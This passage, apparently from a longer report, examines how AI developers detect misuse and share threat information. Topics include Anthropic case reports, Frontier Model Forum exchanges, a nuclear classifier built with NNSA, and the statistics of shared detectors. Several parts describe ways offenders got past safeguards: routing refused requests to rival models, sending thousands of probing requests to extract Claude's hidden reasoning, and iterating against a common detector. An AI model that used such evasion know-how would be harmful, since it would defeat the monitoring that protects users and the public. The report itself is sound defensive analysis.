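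Even a complete set of verdicts would cover only flagged activity. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Decisions API, the option that stores encrypted logs at OpenAI may involve keeping a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated safety review. That sample could help reveal misuse that wasn't flagged, but the documentation doesn't say how OpenAI draws it or whether OpenAI uses it to estimate missed misuse. The automated review would also be a second detector, which could miss the same misuse as the first.

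Some of the checks in this section would not expose any customer's content. A developer could supply planted cases, have the customer run them in its own environment, and get back only the number flagged. The developer could also collect the share of traffic in each score band. Neither company's announcement mentions either check.

Random audits would depend on the customer's reviewers, and a single customer can't read enough conversations to find rare misuse reliably. If 1 in 20,000 unflagged conversations contains misuse, a bank that reads 1,000 of them has about a 5% chance of finding a case. If 60 customers each read 1,000, there is about a 95% chance that at least one finds a case, but the developer would learn of it only if the customers sent back their results.

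## What do AI developers share about misuse, and which parts are worth sharing?

A customer that finds misuse can report it to the model's developer, which can then warn other AI companies. These warnings matter because people blocked by one company often turn to another. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a platform that gave life-science researchers, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. In another case, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

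British fraudsters did much the same when they moved to smaller banks. Sharing information could leave offenders with fewer easy alternatives, but only if the information is still useful to the company that receives it.

### What companies exchange now

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes how the offenders worked and, in many cases, lists identifiers such as web domains, network addresses and social media accounts. It quotes few prompts and includes no classifiers or test sets. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so other companies can't use the report to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

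The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private information exchange. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, they can share ways of getting around a model's safeguards, information about groups that attack or manipulate models, and findings about dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive to improve misuse monitoring, among other safety purposes. The scope is deliberately narrow, so an ordinary romance scam might not qualify.

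The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test datasets of cybersecurity and biology prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or how much the sharing improved their detectors.

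It is less clear whether members share the detectors themselves. *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing proprietary methods for detecting when Chinese companies copy their models. This is weak evidence, and "methods" could mean anything from a written description to working software.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is only a proposal. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed it in August 2026. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange might publish reusable tests, machine-readable policies and detection rules. In September, the alliance joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source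 projects (Linux Foundation, 2026).

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre to improve information sharing between the US government and AI developers. Much of what the government knows about how hostile groups seek dangerous capabilities is classified, so developers can't use it to look for those groups. Several research institutes have made similar proposals.

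| | Status | Identifiers | Descriptions of behaviour | Prompts | Classifiers or rules | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case reports | Running | Yes | Yes | A few quotations | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Running | Allowed | Allowed | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Proposed | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |
| Threat fusion centre | Proposed | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

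### A tip from OpenAI

Companies also warn one another about particular cases. OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender in Kenya who had returned to its platform. Anthropic investigated and found an account that produced political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account and built detections for this pattern.

This shows that a tip can help a company find misuse it might otherwise have missed, but not that a detection rule would have carried over. The same person used an identical template to promote shops, so a rule that flagged every request for 50 posts on one theme would also flag a lot of ordinary marketing. Anthropic's investigators could look at the rest of the account's activity before deciding.

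### The dating-app network

The most useful case for comparing different kinds of information is a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Users saw about three AI personas for every real person and had to pay to keep messaging after using up a quota.

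| Kind of information | Examples from the case | What another company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | Three web domains, a network address, a server address and two app package names | Search its customer records and logs for them |
| Behaviour | Thousands of personas with instructions to hide that they were automated, avoid video calls and follow fixed conversational stages | Look for similar instructions across many accounts |
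| Signals from Anthropic's own product | Links between throwaway customer organisations, and their use of known proxy networks | Build its own version from its own account data |

The identifiers are easy to use and should raise few false alarms while the studio still controls them. But Anthropic observed the network address in April and published it in September, and the studio could have switched to another address by then. The two package names also cover only a few of the apps, and the studio had varied the code between apps so that app stores wouldn't link them.

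Other identifiers cover many sites at once. In a separate case, about 70 fake news sites shared one deployment identifier, which linked them to a single operator. A company that searched for that identifier could find sites that weren't on any published list, at least until the operator set them up differently.

The description of behaviour should stay useful longer, but it may not match what another company sees. The studio used a different provider's small model to suggest replies for its paid workers and to rate how attractive people's faces were. It used an image-editing model to make profile pictures. The provider of the image model would have received requests for portraits but none of the conversations, so a rule about deceptive personas would have matched nothing. A shared domain or network address might still have matched. Anthropic gave the relevant details to these providers directly.

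Even on Claude, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. A guard model that judged one exchange at a time would have found little to flag. The fraud became clear from the number of personas, the links between accounts and how the apps were presented to users.

Another company could look for this combination, but it couldn't copy Anthropic's scores for it. Companies have different sign-up checks, payment systems and customers, so a pattern of accounts that is rare at one may be common at another.

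Descriptions of behaviour can still improve a detector. Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the highest-risk offenders stood out for how they organised the AI's work, and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic then extended its probes to cover this high-risk behaviour. Another company would have to train its own probes, but it could start from the same description.

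### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

Sharing a definition of misuse is especially valuable when few people have the expertise to write one. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to develop a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude for nuclear risks. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a security classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they built a classifier from it.

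NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts that both could see. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts, NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic revised the classifier.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 5.2% of harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8/5.2).

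If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, zero false flags in 80 means the false positive rate on such prompts is probably below about 4%. That is encouraging, but much weaker evidence about false alarms than "zero false positives" suggests.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its live traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. These prompts worked much like the planted cases in the previous section, although testers may phrase requests more openly than real offenders. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic,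 but its announcement gives no detection or false positive rate for that traffic.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Forum's two 2026 updates on information sharing name a company that has adopted the classifier. The Forum's website lists a workstream on AI and nuclear risks, but that doesn't show that another company uses the classifier.

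### Can offenders learn a shared rule?

When more companies use a rule, offenders gain more by learning to avoid it, and more people could leak it. The Russian-linked group in the first section used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around traditional detections faster than defenders can write them, which is a serious problem for signatures.

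But offenders can also learn rules that nobody has shared. In another case in the report, a company tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which Claude normally shows only in summary. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. It could tell from the responses which techniques worked, so it didn't need a copy of Anthropic's rules.

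Users learn something about a rule each time it immediately blocks a request. They learn much less about a rule that quietly sends accounts to investigators, so a leak would do more damage. Companies therefore have better reason to keep such rules within a small group.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that known rules can remain useful. Thousands of mail servers still run SpamAssassin's public rules, and in Teuwen and colleagues' study, a 2014 rule that described a general pattern still detected an infection. Both examples favour sharing general patterns over exact strings, but neither shows how well a rule works against an offender who studies it closely.

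### Could one mistake lock someone out everywhere?

Stolen credentials make this a realistic worry. An API key is a secret code that gives a customer's software access to a model, and anyone who steals it can use the model under the customer's name. One politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks. If Anthropic had mistaken the keys' owners for the attackers and shared their names, other companies could have cut off the victims of the theft.

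The report doesn't describe a mistake spreading through a shared list. The clearest evidence of a mistake that could spread this way comes from outside AI, where Facebook's shared malware list included Microsoft Office files.

Companies that receive a list of banned accounts can limit wrongful bans by investigating matches before acting on them. Suppose one company shares a list of 10,000 banned accounts with five others, and 100 of the accounts belong to innocent people who use all six companies' services. If the five companies ban every match, those 100 people lose access to all six services. If each company investigates first and catches 80% of the mistakes, it wrongly bans 20 people instead of 100.

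If the five companies' mistakes are also independent, the chance that all of them ban the same innocent person is only 0.03% (0.2⁵). But five investigators who read the same misleading summary will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. To make their mistakes more independent, companies have to look at their own evidence, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's tip. In the dating network case, Anthropic also published only infrastructure it believed the studio controlled, which is safer than publishing the name on an account.

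### What happens when everyone uses the same detector?

Companies that share a detector all miss the same attacks. Whether this helps or hurts depends partly on what the offender needs. Suppose five companies each use a detector that misses 10% of attacks. The table compares one shared detector with five whose mistakes are independent.

| | One shared detector | Five independent detectors |
|---|---|---|
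| Chance that an attack gets past at least one company | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that it gets past all five | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average number of companies it gets past | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Offenders who need only one model, such as the virology platform's customers, are more likely to evade independent detectors than a common one. This is an argument for a common detector, especially if some companies would otherwise have a much worse one.

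With independent detectors, though, nearly every attack that gets past one company is caught by another, which can warn the first. With a shared detector, an attack that gets past one company gets past them all, so no company can warn the others. Offenders can also keep trying new techniques, and if each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the shared detector, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of finding one that works at all five companies.

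In practice, detectors from different developers differ but are not independent. Like Biswas's three, they may all miss the same kind of misuse, so companies benefit more from using several detectors if the detectors work in different ways.

False alarms can coincide too, as they did with SpamAssassin's date rule. If several AI companies used the nuclear classifier, a news event could cause a burst of false flags at all of them at once.

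If developers shared test cases instead of detectors, each could keep its own method. Their detectors could still become more alike over time, because developers would all tune them to catch the same examples. The organisation that maintains the test could reduce this effect by keeping some cases secret and regularly replacing others.

### Privacy and competition law

Prompts can contain names, medical details or a customer's trade secrets, so a company can't simply send suspicious conversations to its rivals. Sharing may also violate competition law, particularly if the companies agree on which customers to refuse.

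These problems have already slowed sharing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what member companies could share. The Forum's 2026 issue brief warns that legal uncertainty can still hold back exchanges, and that companies will share less if taking part could require them to report incidents to regulators.

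The Forum's exchange is nevertheless running, with rules that protect intellectual property and are meant to comply with competition law. British banks have pooled data on fraudulent applications since 2004, which also suggests that competitors can cooperate lawfully. But conversations with an AI model can reveal much more about a person than a loan application does, so the banks' arrangement may not suit the sharing of prompts.

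The nuclear project avoided much of the privacy problem by using invented prompts. Companies could do the same for other kinds of misuse, although an invented prompt may lack the details that made the real one hard to detect. Companies may increasingly have to rely on invented prompts, because customers who keep their own monitoring data may send the developer only an alert's category and severity.

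### What to include with a shared case

The issue brief warns that companies can share too much as well as too little, because information without context gives recipients more work and little benefit. MITRE's rule for password guessing, with its list of settings to choose locally, is a good model. For the dating network, a similar package could contain:

- each domain and network address, with the date Anthropic last saw the studio use it and the evidence for the link
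- a description of the behaviour, including which parts also occur in ordinary companion apps
- invented examples of the studio's instructions, together with harmless instructions that resemble them
- the number of accounts that Anthropic's own rule flagged, and how many turned out to be innocent.

The invented examples are probably the most useful part for a company with a different product, because it can test its detector on them right away without seeing anyone's conversations. If the package has 100 deceptive examples and 100 harmless ones, and the detector flags only 30 of the deceptive ones, the company has found a serious gap. If the detector flags none of the harmless ones, its false positive rate on similar apps is probably below 3%. The company would still have to set the detector's threshold on its own traffic.

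A trained classifier is most worth sharing when the recipient couldn't reasonably build one. For example, a small developer has no access to NNSA's experts and may see too few conversations about nuclear weapons to train a classifier. For more common misuse, such as scams, a company can usually find examples of its own to train on. Even in the nuclear case, the list of signs may be more useful than the classifier, because each developer could apply it to its own models and inputs.

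Recipients should also report what they find. If one company searches for the studio's network address and discovers that a university now uses it, the others need to know before they block it.
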